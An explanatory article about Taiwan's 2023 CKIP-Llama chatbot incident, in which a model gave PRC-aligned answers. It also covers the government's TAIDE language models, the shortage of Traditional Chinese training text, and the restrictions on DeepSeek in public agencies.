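# TAIDE, the CKIP-Llama incident and Taiwan's response to PRC-aligned AI

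## What happened with CKIP-Llama-2-7b in October 2023

CKIP-Llama-2-7b was an experimental Chinese-language chatbot from Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy. A researcher there put it online in October 2023 and withdrew it within days, after users found that it answered basic questions, such as the date of National Day, as if the user lived in the People's Republic of China (PRC). The project was minor, but the embarrassment added to a debate in Taiwan over how to deal with AI systems that have learned much of their Chinese from PRC sources. The government was already building a Taiwanese model, called TAIDE, and in 2025 it restricted the public sector's use of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI service. Another option is to supply Taiwanese data and instructions to models developed elsewhere.

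### Taiwan and the two Chinese scripts

In 1949 the Communists won the Chinese Civil War and founded the PRC in Beijing, while the defeated Kuomintang (KMT) moved the government of the Republic of China (ROC) to Taiwan. The state that governs the island is still officially called the ROC. Beijing claims sovereignty over Taiwan under its "One China Principle", as the international citizen-journalism site Global Voices explains in its account of the affair. People in Taiwan disagree about what the ROC is and how close it should be to the mainland. Most of them do not identify as Chinese, according to *Taiwanese AI taken down after it repeats Chinese government line* (2023) by the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia, which cites several opinion polls.

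Many everyday questions in Chinese therefore have two answers. National Day is 10 October in the ROC and 1 October in the PRC. The ROC's anthem is "The Three Principles of the People" and the PRC's is "The March of the Volunteers". In October 2023 the ROC's president was Tsai Ing-wen and the PRC's was Xi Jinping.

Written Chinese also has two scripts. In 1956 the PRC began simplifying its characters to raise literacy, eventually changing about 2,000 of them. Simplified Chinese is now standard there and in Singapore, while Taiwan and Hong Kong kept the older forms, known as Traditional Chinese. A computer can convert one script into the other almost instantly, but a plain conversion doesn't change the vocabulary. The word for "software" is *ruanjian* in the PRC and *ruanti* in Taiwan, and a character converter only rewrites the PRC word in Traditional characters. More elaborate converters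 replace vocabulary too. Neither kind corrects dates or names, so a Simplified sentence that gives National Day as 1 October will still give that date after conversion.

### How a language model learns its answers

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which may be a character, a word or part of a word. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, it does this over an enormous body of text. The training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, to make the correct token more probable. In fine-tuning, developers continue training on a smaller set of examples, usually questions with sample answers, which shape how the model responds to users. A 2025 lecture at National Taiwan University describes the two stages as the same task with different training material. Each later stage starts with the parameters from the previous one, so what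 a model learned early can remain in the finished product.

One example in the lecture is the boiling point of water. A sentence about it would naturally end with "one hundred degrees", but if the text has just mentioned low pressure, fifty may be better. Questions about "our country" work in much the same way. If the prompt doesn't indicate which country the user means, the answer will tend to follow whichever country the training text made most probable.

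Pre-training a model from scratch is expensive, so small research groups seldom do it. Instead, they take a base model, usually an open-weight one whose parameters anyone can download, and train it further. Academia Sinica's researcher did this, so several groups influenced what the chatbot learned.

### The release and the withdrawal

CKIP stands for Chinese Knowledge and Information Processing, a research group that the academy's institutes for information science and linguistics formed in 1986. The CKIP Lab builds electronic dictionaries, collections of Mandarin text and other shared tools for processing Chinese. Llama 2 is an open-weight model that the American company Meta released in July 2023, and "7b" refers to its smallest version, with about seven billion parameters.

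The academy's narrow aim was to improve Llama 2's handling of Traditional Chinese, and the resulting model could generate analyses of historical figures and events from the Ming and Qing dynasties (Ting and Chung, 2023, *Local AI taken offline after China mix-up*). Taiwanese media put the cost at NT$300,000, a little over US$9,000.

According to Academia Sinica's June 2024 report on the affair, publicity for the model began on Friday, 6 October 2023. The researcher released it on GitHub, a code-sharing site, on 7 October and withdrew it on 9 October, the day before the ROC's National Day.

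By then users had posted the model's answers. It gave 1 October as National Day, "The March of the Volunteers" as the national anthem and Xi Jinping as the country's leader. A question about the constitution reportedly drew a response about the PRC's constitution. The model also gave its nationality as Chinese, its makers as a laboratory at Fudan University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and its residence as a cluster of servers at the latter. Most of these answers are mildly PRC-aligned, in that they assume a PRC setting without arguing for anything. The PRC's *Global Times* focused on a more strongly aligned answer. Its article *Taiwan 'self-developed' AI language model says 'the island belongs to China'* (2023) presented the model as a product that Taiwanese media had "bragged" about and that, when reporters asked, assigned the island to the PRC.

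The academy said in two official statements that the model was a partial result of individual researchers' work and not an official product, that it was not meant as a Taiwanese ChatGPT, and that it had no connection with TAIDE. The researcher in charge told the press that questions about the anthem, National Day and the constitution had not been anticipated when the model was designed. The academy's president, James Liao, told the press that the researcher was "keen to speed things up" and had released the program before fully testing it so that the public could help him test it.

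Politicians from both main parties treated the matter as a security issue. Fan Yun, a legislator from the ruling Democratic Progressive Party, called it "an information security issue and an issue of cognitive warfare". Sean Liao of the KMT, which favours closer ties with Beijing, worried on Facebook that data might be entering Taiwan's systems unnoticed, a risk he rated above that from TikTok. Legislators questioned the academy, and some proposed freezing part of its budget. On 1 November the academy formed a study group.

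Nothing in the published accounts points to a deliberate adversary, which the term "cognitive warfare" implies. The researcher chose the training data himself from publicly available datasets, and the problem came to light because he invited the public to test the model. Sean Liao's concern that a developer can import a point of view along with free data without noticing is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on malice.

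### How the researcher built the model

CKIP-Llama-2-7b had two base models: Meta's Llama-2-7b and Atom-7B, a Chinese-made derivative of Llama-2-7b. According to the *Atom-7B* model card, Llama中文社区 ("Llama Chinese Community") and its partner AtomEcho continued Llama-2-7b's pre-training on large Chinese datasets. The card lists public web pages (encyclopedias, books, blogs, news, official announcements and fiction), Chinese Wikipedia, 200 gigabytes from the open Chinese corpus WuDao, about 150 datasets from Chinese language-processing competitions, and parts of two other collections. It does not break the data down by country or script. The group and AtomEcho also extended the model's vocabulary to 65,000 entries, which by their own measurement made encoding and decoding Chinese about 350% faster.

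The researcher also added text of his own choosing. Ting and Chung name Wikipedia in Traditional Chinese and the abstracts of Taiwanese academic theses, and Taiwanese media also mentioned Ming and Qing documents and other classical Chinese. Little of this looks like a source of PRC-aligned answers. Wikipedia is a partial exception, because writers from all over the Chinese-speaking world edit a single Chinese edition. Its software displays the same article in Traditional or Simplified characters, so an article in Traditional characters may have a mainland author.

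The researcher fine-tuned the model on two sets of instructions and answers: COIG-PC, from the Chinese Open Instruction Generalist project, and a Chinese version of dolly-15k. According to James Liao, the researcher had merely converted Simplified Chinese data into Traditional characters.

Global Voices and the academy both describe the two datasets as mainland Chinese, which is wrong, or at best half right, for dolly-15k. Databricks, an American software company, published the original in April 2023, and its employees in the United States had written the roughly 15,000 examples in English. Translation into Chinese may have introduced mainland vocabulary, but these examples are unlikely to have led the model to name Xi Jinping as "our" leader. If the fine-tuning data caused the problem, COIG-PC is much more likely to be the source.

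### The academy's three causes

In the June 2024 report, Academia Sinica attributed the answers to ambiguous prompts, hallucination and poor data-handling practices.

Its example of an ambiguous prompt is the word for "leader". Taiwanese speakers ordinarily call their head of state the president, *zongtong*. The word in the prompt, *lingdaoren*, is common in PRC news about senior officials, so a model trained on a lot of such news will tend to complete "our country's leader" with Xi's name. The same reasoning applies to "When is National Day?", which names no country. It explains the remaining answers less well. A question about who made the chatbot is not ambiguous. Neither is the question Global Times reporters typed in, which asked which country the island of Taiwan belongs to. The first answer they got, "China", is somewhat ambiguous, given the ROC's full name, but the second was "the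 People's Republic of China".

Hallucination usually means a fluent statement that is false or unsupported. The term describes these answers but does not explain why nearly all the reported errors pointed to the PRC. If the model had merely been making things up, its errors should have involved various dates and countries. Some of the consistency may come from selection, because users had more reason to share shocking answers than correct ones. It is hard to judge how much without a count of all the answers.

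When *Global Times* reporters lowered the model's top-K setting to below 50, its answer changed from "China" to the more specific "People's Republic of China". This setting limits each next token to the K most probable candidates, so if the PRC answer had been a rare slip, lowering it should have made that answer rarer. A couple of prompts from a newspaper with an obvious interest in the result is thin evidence, but it suggests that the association was strong in the model.

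Of the three causes, only the handling of data can explain the direction of the errors. Liu Yu-cheng, a sociologist at Soochow University in Taipei, made this point in an interview with 陳 (2023), in *AI的價值觀* ("The values of AI"). He said the developers took material from several PRC databases and converted the script, but left the wording that PRC writers prefer unchanged. James Liao similarly concluded that Traditional Chinese data matter in their own right, and he promised an audit mechanism.

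### Which data produced the answers

The academy's explanation points to the fine-tuning sets. Lee Yuh-jye, a research fellow at the academy who also worked on TAIDE, however, told the Taipei Times that the problem was caused by web content from China that had reached the chatbot through Llama 2. A careful developer could easily replace a few thousand converted examples in the fine-tuning sets, but every Taiwanese project that builds on someone else's model would inherit a fault in the base model.

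Lee's version, taken literally, is doubtful because Llama 2's pre-training text contained so little Chinese. Meta's table of the languages in that text lists Chinese at 0.13% and English at almost 90%. The text totalled two trillion tokens, so if Meta measured the shares in tokens, about 2.6 billion were Chinese. That is enough for Xi Jinping and 1 October to have appeared many times, but it is a weak basis for a model to consistently answer as a PRC resident would. The English text would also have included plenty about Taiwan.

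Lee's explanation becomes quite plausible if "via Llama 2" includes Atom-7B, a version of Llama 2 whose makers had trained it on exactly the kind of material he had in mind. The researcher's choice of that base model may then have mattered as much as his choice of instructions. Press coverage mostly overlooked Atom-7B. Kun-Lin Hsieh, a technology commentator quoted by Radio Free Asia, blamed a dataset from a Beijing company, Stardust AI, and other dialogue material in Simplified Chinese.

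The chatbot's account of its origin supports a firmer inference than the rest. It gave its birthday as 7 February 2023. Meta's documentation says Llama 2's pre-training text ended in September 2022, so the original Llama 2 is very unlikely to have learned this date from the web. A model can invent a date, but it is much less likely to come up with two real institutions and a matching date by chance, and Fudan's language-processing laboratory did release a chatbot, MOSS, in February 2023. One of the Chinese datasets, used either in Atom-7B's pre-training or in fine-tuning, probably contained dialogues with a Fudan chatbot. This may have been unintentional, since developers in 2023 often trained one chatbot on another's conversations, and a self-introduction is easy to overlook among so many examples.

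No such clue exists for the answers about National Day, the anthem and the leader, and any layer that contained enough PRC text could have produced them. The Taiwanese text that the researcher added would not necessarily have displaced what was already there. *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) describes a comparable procedure, continuing the pre-training of the chat version of Llama-2-7b on Traditional Chinese. The model's knowledge remained about the same, but it became less reliable and more prone to repeat itself. The study did not examine political questions or use CKIP's model. Still, the result lends some support to both sides of the academy's dispute, because a base model's knowledge can survive further training on Traditional Chinese, and that training can make the model less reliable.

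A simple experiment could separate the causes. It would put the same questions, in the same characters, to the original Llama-2-7b, to Atom-7B, and to copies of each fine-tuned on COIG-PC alone or on the Chinese dolly-15k alone. An answer naming Xi as "our" leader would be traceable to the base model if Atom-7B already gave it, and to the instruction data if it appeared only after fine-tuning on COIG-PC. Neither Liao nor Lee described such a test when they explained the incident to the press. Lee stated in the Taipei Times that the web content "was determined to be the source", but did not indicate who determined it or how. Until someone makes this comparison, the safest reading is that PRC material entered at two or more points and that the relative influence of each is unknown.

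### Why a Taiwanese researcher used Simplified data

Academia Sinica also explained in its report why its researchers used PRC material. Text from Taiwan was costly to use because developers had to clear copyright and protect personal information, whereas datasets from abroad could be downloaded under free licences. The project had a budget of NT$300,000, so the foreign datasets were the obvious choice.

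More money would not have completely solved the problem. Taiwanese social media produce a great deal of text, but Lee considers much of it unfit for training without heavy editing because it is full of gibberish, passing slang and quarrels on the forums PTT and Dcard. Eric Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Artificial Intelligence Association, told the Taipei Times that developers can keep PRC influence out of a model either by converting Simplified text to Traditional or by excluding material from China. Liao and Liu blamed conversion for the October answers, and it seems unlikely to work because it leaves the content intact. Exclusion addresses the content, but Huang warned that it may leave a model with too little to learn from, which would worsen hallucinations and limit the model's uses.

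Chang Kai-hsin, who teaches law at Tunghai University, said the obstacle was copyright. The safest legal course is to ask every owner for permission, which is impossible for the amount of text a language model needs. Gathering text from the web without permission carries privacy and copyright risks. American companies accept those risks and plead fair use, a defence that courts decide case by case. Taiwan had no rules on AI and copyright when Chang spoke, though he thought its Copyright Act was precise enough to need little rewriting. In his view, the restrictions worsened an existing shortage of Traditional Chinese text and affected government-funded projects most.

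## The case for a Taiwanese model: TAIDE and its critics

TAIDE, the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine, is the Taiwanese government's family of language models. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which funds and coordinates public research, started the project in April 2023, six months before the CKIP incident. Professors from several universities develop the models. The council's National Center for High-performance Computing (NCHC) supplies the computing power, and another council institute collects the training text.

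### What the NSTC wants from TAIDE

Wu Tsung-tsong, then the council's minister, presented the first results in June 2023. He wanted a model whose output "conforms to the idiom of most Taiwanese" and reflects local values and customs, according to NSTC's *Industry, government and academia gathered to witness the release* (2023). The council doubts that foreign companies will provide this, because they choose training data for the largest markets. In December 2024 it estimated that Simplified Chinese made up at most 2% of OpenAI's training data and Traditional Chinese less than 0.1%, according to 監察院's *調查報告* ("Investigation report", 2025). 監察院, the Control Yuan, investigates the other branches of Taiwan's government and opened this inquiry because of the CKIP incident.

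In Taiwan Panorama's *TAIDE* (2026), Chang Chau-lyan, who heads the NCHC, says 90% of the Chinese-language text in mainstream models comes from China. The article concludes that such a model "inevitably answers from a Chinese perspective" when asked about Taiwan. Other supporters worry more about American influence. Chien Lee-feng, an industry adviser to the cabinet, told officials that ChatGPT's answers in Chinese rely on English material and would Americanise Taiwanese users without their noticing.

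The council's second concern is data security. Tsai Tzong-han, who leads TAIDE's model team, pointed out in a 2024 Taiwan FactCheck Center interview, *台版ChatGPT「TAIDE」為何重要?* ("Why does TAIDE, the Taiwanese ChatGPT, matter?"), that civil servants can't paste confidential documents into a foreign company's chatbot. An agency can run TAIDE on its own machines, so the documents stay within the agency. An unmodified Llama would give the same protection, so this is an argument for open weights in general, and for TAIDE only if it does the agency's work better.

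Tsai also argued that Taiwan would lose the ability to develop models if it relied on foreign ones for long. People in Taiwan often discuss this as a question of "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can build, run or adapt under its own control. Chang divides it into sovereignty over data, computing power and the model itself.

Finally, the council wants TAIDE to be a base that others can adapt. Wu expected firms and agencies to choose a version that suited their needs and budget and then train it further. Chang says that many people mistake TAIDE for a planned Taiwanese ChatGPT, but "that was never the idea". TAIDE concentrates on five office tasks: translating Chinese into English, translating English into Chinese, writing emails, writing articles and summarising. Wu had somewhat larger hopes in 2023, when he told a news conference that TAIDE should give Taiwan an edge in the Chinese-language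 AI market, according to the Taipei Times.

### How the team makes a TAIDE model

Every TAIDE release so far builds on an open-weight model from an American company, either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, rather than a Chinese-made base like Atom-7B. The base model supplies most of the general knowledge and whatever outlook its training text contained. Meta and Google also train on some Simplified Chinese text from the web, however.

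Next the team extends the vocabulary, the list of tokens into which the model divides its text. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 entries, few of them Chinese, and the model represents a Chinese character missing from the list as three separate bytes. The team added 24,720 Chinese characters and common words, according to Li's *TAIDE*, a summary on an engineer's web page. As with Atom-7B, this speeds up the processing of Chinese. It also lets the model fit more text into a single conversation. Adding the entries doesn't give the model any knowledge or opinions, and it learns their meanings only in the next stage.

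That stage is continued pre-training on Taiwanese text. The team negotiates with each rights holder to limit the copyright risk. Its sources include the Central News Agency, the Public Television Service, legislative databases and several dictionaries. Li reports that the model built on Llama 2 was trained on 41.44 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, which is about 2% of Llama 2's original training text but roughly sixteen times the Chinese in it. Continued pre-training can therefore change what the model knows about Taiwan and which country it assumes when a question names none, though it does not erase the rest of what the model learned.

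The ratio was less favourable with the next base model, Llama 3, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens. TAIDE's 43 billion tokens equal 0.3% of that.

In fine-tuning, the team trains the model on examples of the five tasks, conversations with several turns, and requests it should decline. This changes how the model responds more than what it knows. It is also the stage where setting a political stance takes the least data, because a few hundred examples can teach a model that "our president" means Taiwan's president. The effect may not extend to questions that look very different from the examples.

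Testing changes a model only if its developers fix the problems they find, and CKIP's researcher had left those fixes until after the release. After testing, TAIDE's developers publish the weights. Anyone can then fine-tune the model again or give it new standing instructions, so its stance in use depends partly on whoever deploys it.

### The releases

The main releases are as follows, with dates from TAIDE's *Key Research and Development Activities Timeline*.

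| Date | Model | Base |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2023 | TAIDE 7B (preview) | LLaMA |
| 15 April 2024 | TAIDE-LX-7B | Llama 2 |
| 29 April 2024 | Llama3-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat-Alpha1 | Llama 3 |
| 11 February 2025 | Llama-3.1-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat | Llama 3.1 |
| 22 August 2025 | Gemma-3-TAIDE-12b-Chat | Gemma 3 |
| 13 February 2026 | Gemma-3-TAIDE-12b-Chat-2602 | Gemma 3 |

The timeline lists Llama 2 as the base of the June 2023 preview, but Meta did not release Llama 2 until July. The base must have been the original LLaMA, which the council named in its announcement on the day of the preview. The team also made a 13-billion-parameter model for academic research.

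After Meta released Llama 3 on 19 April 2024, Taiwanese users asked for a Traditional Chinese version, and the TAIDE team trained and tested one in four days, according to NCHC's *TAIDE has achieved success in one year* (2024). Li puts the training at 2,336 hours of Nvidia H100 chip time, equivalent to about 24 chips running for the whole four days. The Llama 3.1 version can handle 131,000 tokens of text at once, up from about 8,000.

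The team moved to Gemma 3, a larger base model from a different supplier. The February 2026 update added mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning that uses a smaller, carefully chosen set of text. TAIDE's developers say this improved the model's grasp of Taiwanese culture, geography and history and made its Chinese sound less like a translation. Their decision to add it suggests that the first Gemma version was weaker on local matters than they wanted. In June 2026 the February model was still the newest one TAIDE listed on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

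The team and the council have compared TAIDE favourably with other models. Tsai said in 2024 that its performance on the five tasks was close to that of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. OpenAI had by then been selling the much stronger GPT-4 for a year. In November 2024 the council told the Control Yuan that the 8-billion-parameter TAIDE did almost as well on the five tasks as Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and that it scored far higher for accuracy than the ordinary Llama 3 of the same size. If so, an agency could do similar office work on much cheaper hardware. But the council was evaluating its own model on tasks it had trained the model to do.

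### Who uses it

TAIDE had passed 170,000 downloads by February 2025, according to RTI's *Taiwan's version of ChatGPT "TAIDE" downloaded over 170,000 times* (2025). Recent downloads are more modest. In June 2026, the ten TAIDE models shown on Hugging Face had about 4,200 downloads between them over the past month. The Llama 3.1 version from early 2025 still had more downloads than the newest one. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one person may download a model many times and a whole ministry may use a single download.

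Organisations were slow to adopt TAIDE at first. Jao (2024) interviewed developers and early adopters for a master's thesis, *The development of the 'Taiwanese ChatGPT'*, and found that no organisation in the study had formally put the model to use. The adopters liked its data security, low computing cost and freedom to customise, but found it hard to install and use without a specialist firm's help. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) later reported that 60 firms had used its shared computing platform in 2024 and that 22 of them had chosen to fine-tune TAIDE. Universities have used TAIDE as the basis for an agricultural question-answering system and for chat programs in Taiwanese and Hakka.

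One of these projects is a chatbot that pupils at a primary school in Tainan use on tablets to practise Taiwanese and English. Lee Chang-Shing's team at the National University of Tainan began the pilot in September 2024. The team had first tried a translation model from Meta, but it handled Taiwanese cultural expressions in the school's materials poorly. The team now uses TAIDE for translation and a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's Whisper for speech recognition.

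Lee told Thian in *Taiwan's experience getting a local-language AI past the classroom door* (November 2026) that the early difficulties had little to do with language. Logging in took too long, so the team gave pupils scratch cards with a code. Some teachers feared extra work or losing control of a lesson, and the team simplified the screens and sent people to help. Lessons also depended on a connection to NCHC's servers. The team is now moving the models onto computers in the school, which it can do because the weights are open. These findings are about getting a tool into use, and don't establish whether the children learned more or whether a current model from elsewhere would translate the same phrases equally well.

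### What critics object to

Small models hold less knowledge than large ones, and TAIDE's are small. In September 2026 MODA published the results of a test of 188 models on Taiwan's language, its society and culture, and its values. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took the first three places, according to 吳 (2026), in *數發部台灣主權AI評測出爐 本土模型「雅婷智慧」奪第4* ("Results of MODA's sovereign AI test: local model Yating comes fourth"). This weakens the claim that foreign models inevitably reflect a Chinese view of Taiwan. Scale seems to have compensated for much of the shortage of Taiwanese text, at least on the matters that MODA tested. Fourth place went to Yating, a Taiwanese model, rather than to TAIDE, so local developers can evidently get close to the leading foreign models.

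The council replies that TAIDE does not compete with commercial models, and that they affect it but do not threaten it. The Control Yuan was not reassured. Taiwanese banks, hospitals and manufacturers, including TSMC, were already adopting commercial AI services that work immediately and connect to software they own. Organisations seldom switch once they have chosen a system. The investigators feared that TAIDE, like many government apps before it, could end up with hardly any users.

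Another objection concerns the word "sovereign". Hou Yi-hsiu, then secretary-general of the Taiwan AI Academy Foundation, compared building on a foreign model to teaching a foreign student, who keeps an accent however long the training lasts. By Chang's three criteria, TAIDE does well on data, fairly well on computing, which takes place in Taiwan on American-designed chips, and least well on the model. The existing TAIDE models are safe because Meta and Google can't take back weights that the NCHC has already downloaded, but the next one depends on an American company publishing another base model.

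TAIDE's team accepted this dependence because adapting an existing model takes far less computing than training one from scratch. Meta used about 184,000 chip-hours to train the smallest Llama 2, on a chip older than the H100, while TAIDE's team used about 1,530 H100 hours to adapt it. Taiwan could pay for the larger amount of computing, but training from scratch would also require trillions of tokens of text, and a shortage of text was the original problem.

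Critics also call the project slow. Hou said in February 2025 that competitors released a new version every three months, while TAIDE had just gone almost ten months without one. Yao Chin-min, NCHC's deputy head, answered that Taiwan could not follow every update from Meta and had to decide each time whether retraining was worthwhile. The four-day Llama 3 model suggests that training time is not what slows the team, and staffing probably matters more. The project had six full-time engineers and 32 part-time staff in its first phase, but only two full-time engineers and 22 part-time staff in its second. Collecting licensed text also takes people who can negotiate, and the council told the Control Yuan that it had trouble recruiting them.

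Jao found that users of the forum PTT mostly attacked the government's spending on TAIDE, both before and after the first release, whereas discussion on Facebook was neutral to positive. It is hard to establish how much the government has spent. The Taipei Times, reporting on Wu's news conference in June 2023, put the budget at NT$2 billion to NT$3 billion (US$65 million to US$98 million). The models alone are very unlikely to have cost that much. At US$3 an hour, a plausible rent for an H100, the two training runs that Li describes would have cost less than US$12,000 together. Salaries and licences cost far more than that, but the budget probably also includes computing equipment.

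Unlike PTT's users, the Control Yuan thought the government was putting too little effort into TAIDE, and it asked the cabinet to consider whether a temporary project was the right form for it. After cuts to the council's budget in early 2025, the NCHC warned that the project would achieve less. The council seems to have renewed its commitment since then. According to Chuang's *NSTC forms task force to lead Taiwan's multimodal AI foundation model development*, the council set up a task force in April 2026 for a Taiwanese model that handles images and sound as well as text, reversing its earlier doubts about TAIDE.

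### Supplying the data to everyone

Hou also proposed that the government collect and clear Taiwanese text so that foreign developers could train on it as well as local ones, which would be useful whether or not TAIDE succeeded. The Control Yuan's findings show that the government was far from doing this. TAIDE's team had obtained only 58 datasets from the public sector, mostly by approaching offices one at a time, and the government's open-data site held just two of them in full. After a meeting in August 2023, MODA had offered the team about 1,700 datasets, but the team used none of them and MODA never found out. Most government open data is tables and lists, which are of little use for teaching a model to write.

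MODA opened the Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus on 24 December 2025 with 600 million tokens from more than 200 agencies. MODA's *Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus Goes Online!* describes a standard licence, written with the government's intellectual property office so that developers don't have to negotiate with each owner. The corpus held 1.2 billion tokens when MODA's *Government Supports AI Through Open Data* named TAIDE and Google among the developers that had applied to use it. By December 2026 it had reached 6.5 billion, according to 蕃新聞's *台灣主權AI語料庫近一年成長逾10倍 規模達65億Tokens* (2026) ("Taiwan's sovereign AI corpus grows more than tenfold in about a year, to 6.5 billion tokens").

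This is still very little compared with the training data of a modern model. Google's technical report on Gemma 3 gives a pre-training total of 12 trillion tokens for the 12-billion-parameter version, which TAIDE now builds on. The whole corpus would be about 0.05% of that. It is also only about 15% of the amount TAIDE's team used for its Llama 3 model, though the two counts measure tokens somewhat differently.

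The contents of the data also matter. The Ministry of Environment supplied about 3.5 billion of the 6.5 billion tokens, largely research on water quality, climate and conservation. Training on this material may not teach a model how Taiwanese people talk about their history. Without the ministry's tokens, the share falls to about one token in 4,000.

Developers can give the corpus more weight than its share of the data would give it by repeating good text several times or saving it for mid-training, as TAIDE's team did with Taiwanese data in its February 2026 model. Small amounts can also make a large difference where a model has had almost no training data. The corpus includes about 20 million tokens of Hakka material that MODA obtained from the Hakka Affairs Council, as well as transcripts of Taiwanese-language television programmes.

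A greater weakness is that MODA can't decide what developers do with the text. Google's application to use the corpus doesn't mean it has trained a model on it, or that it would give Taiwanese sources more weight than mainland ones where they disagree. The government can decide how TAIDE uses the text, but far fewer people use TAIDE than use Google's models. Offering the corpus to both Google and TAIDE costs little, though, and TAIDE needs the text anyway.

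Private companies joined the effort in 2026. *TAIONE foundation launches with NT$300 million to build Taiwan's open source AI* (Jing, 2026) reports that the TAIONE Open Source Foundation started work on 30 July with NT$300 million of private money to spend over three years on open-source AI, including sovereign AI. Wistron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, has promised three years of support for what *Wistron backs Taiwan's sovereign AI effort with 2.4 million computing hours* (Lee, 2026) calls Taiwan's first open-source language model. That description is questionable because TAIDE's weights have been available since 2024, though "open source" can also mean publishing the training data and code. Wistron is separately giving 2.4 million hours of AI computing in 2026. If those are hours on a modern chip, they would be enough to pre-train a model the size of the smallest Llama 2 several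 times over, given enough training text.

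## The case for keeping DeepSeek out of government

While TAIDE's team worked on a Taiwanese model, the government began keeping DeepSeek's models out of its offices. DeepSeek, a Chinese company based in Hangzhou, released R1 in January 2025 and claimed that it matched OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek's app and website send every question to the company's servers, but its models are open-weight, so people can also run them without those servers.

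Taiwanese officials gave two main reasons for restricting DeepSeek. Data that civil servants type into the service could reach the PRC authorities (the data risk), and its answers could reflect PRC censorship and politics (the content risk). A measure that removes one risk can leave the other in place.

### What the government ordered

On 31 January 2025 MODA told public bodies to restrict their use of DeepSeek's products. Its notice, *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*, covers central and local agencies, public schools, state-owned enterprises, administrative corporations, and public venues that agencies run or contract out. Ministries must also ensure that government-funded foundations and the critical infrastructure providers in their sectors comply. Private citizens and most private firms can still use DeepSeek.

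MODA's reasons concerned data only. It wrote that DeepSeek was a Chinese product, which raised concerns about cross-border transmission and leaks.

On 3 February Premier Cho Jung-tai announced a ban on DeepSeek in all government agencies. Free Malaysia Today's *Taiwan bans govt departments from using DeepSeek* (2025) described this as tougher language, though the Taipei Times reported that MODA had already told departments they could not use the service. The Taipei Times also reported that Cho gave new reasons, citing ideological censorship, biased training data and possible breaches of copyright. The cabinet's spokeswoman said public universities and research institutions could use DeepSeek with approval. NSTC minister Wu Cheng-wen advised them to download the model to computers that held no personal data.

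### From a 2019 rule to a 2025 law

The order applied principles that the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, first issued in April 2019. They cover information systems and services that directly or indirectly endanger national cyber security and affect government operations or social stability. An agency may buy or use such a product only if its work requires it and no alternative exists. Under the 2022 version, the agency's chief information security officer must approve the request, then the chief information security officer of the agency above it, and then the national authority for cyber security. Even then, only designated staff may use the product, and only in a designated area.

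The cabinet had first aimed the rule at Chinese products but widened it to any foreign device that posed a risk, Lin reported in the Taipei Times. But an Executive Yuan letter of December 2020 explicitly prohibited mainland Chinese brands of software, hardware and services for official work, wherever they were made, and gave agencies until the end of 2021 to replace what they had. Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek's, were therefore formally off limits to officials before DeepSeek had released anything. In its 2025 announcements, the government mainly told officials that the old ban applied to a product that had suddenly become famous.

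The legislature has since put the ban into law. The amended *Cyber Security Management Act* (2025), in force since 1 December 2025, forbids government agencies to download, install or use products harmful to national cyber security. It keeps an exception for official duties that cannot be done any other way, and its definition of a government agency excludes the military and intelligence services. The rule is looser for infrastructure providers, state enterprises and certain foundations (about 350 bodies by MODA's count), where the ministry in charge of each sector "may restrict or prohibit" such products. Officials who break the rules face disciplinary action, but the Act sets no specific fine for using a banned product.

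The Act does not name China, but MODA's review regulations, which took effect the same day, refer to it indirectly. When an agency reports a suspicious product, MODA normally assesses the risk and examines a list of the product's components. If the product is a mainland brand, meaning its company is registered under PRC law, MODA can skip that examination and alert other agencies immediately.

The ban remained in force in 2026. At a meeting in July, officials confirmed that it covers all mainland brands of software, hardware and information services, according to the Administration for Cyber Security's *115年資訊（安）主管資安研習交流會議紀錄* (2026) ("Minutes of the 2026 meeting of information security managers"). A public university's June 2026 list of banned products includes DeepSeek, TikTok's owner ByteDance and the image generator Dreamina, along with Chinese makers of drones and 3D printers.

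### Why Chinese models carry a content risk

Taiwan's National Security Bureau (NSB) has pointed out that PRC intelligence and cyber security laws oblige companies to hand over user data to the authorities. The data risk therefore doesn't depend on DeepSeek's intentions.

The content risk also has a basis in PRC law. The PRC's interim measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites separatism or harms national unity (Article 4, reproduced in Japanese in Ito and Takaguchi 2025). A chatbot that called Taiwan an independent country would probably break this rule.

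A Chinese national standard in force since November 2025 sets out how providers of public generative AI services should comply. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). Before collecting text from a source, a provider checks a random sample and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It then filters everything it collects. Text from Taiwan counts as "foreign", and a provider that uses foreign text must combine it with domestic text.

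The standard also requires at least 90% of the model's sampled answers to be free of the listed risks. The requirement applies to the model's direct output, before any further processing, so a company can't comply just by adding a filter to its app. The political requirements are therefore likely to affect the weights that people download. CSET described a 2024 draft as focused mainly on preventing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable.

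R1 came out before the final standard took effect, but the 2023 measures already applied, and the committee behind the standard had published similar technical guidance in February 2024. DeepSeek helped draft the final version. CSET is unsure how far the authorities can enforce the stricter provisions, because Chinese companies release new models so quickly.

### Which measures deal with which risk

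An agency that runs DeepSeek on its own computers keeps its documents in-house, as with TAIDE, provided the surrounding software doesn't send them elsewhere. But running the model locally doesn't change what it learned in training. Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security tested the downloaded version for its *DeepSeek AI 離線下載模型資安測試報告* ("Security test report on the offline DeepSeek AI model") and concluded that it easily gave wrong answers about the ROC and had weak safeguards against misuse. The institute advised against using it for any purpose, which is stricter than Wu's advice to universities, which dealt only with the data risk.

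Further training may not remove the slant either. Ito and Takaguchi found that it persisted in some models that other developers had built from Chinese ones.

| Measure | Data risk | Content risk |
|---|---|---|
| Banning DeepSeek from official work | Removed there, if staff comply | Removed there, if staff comply |
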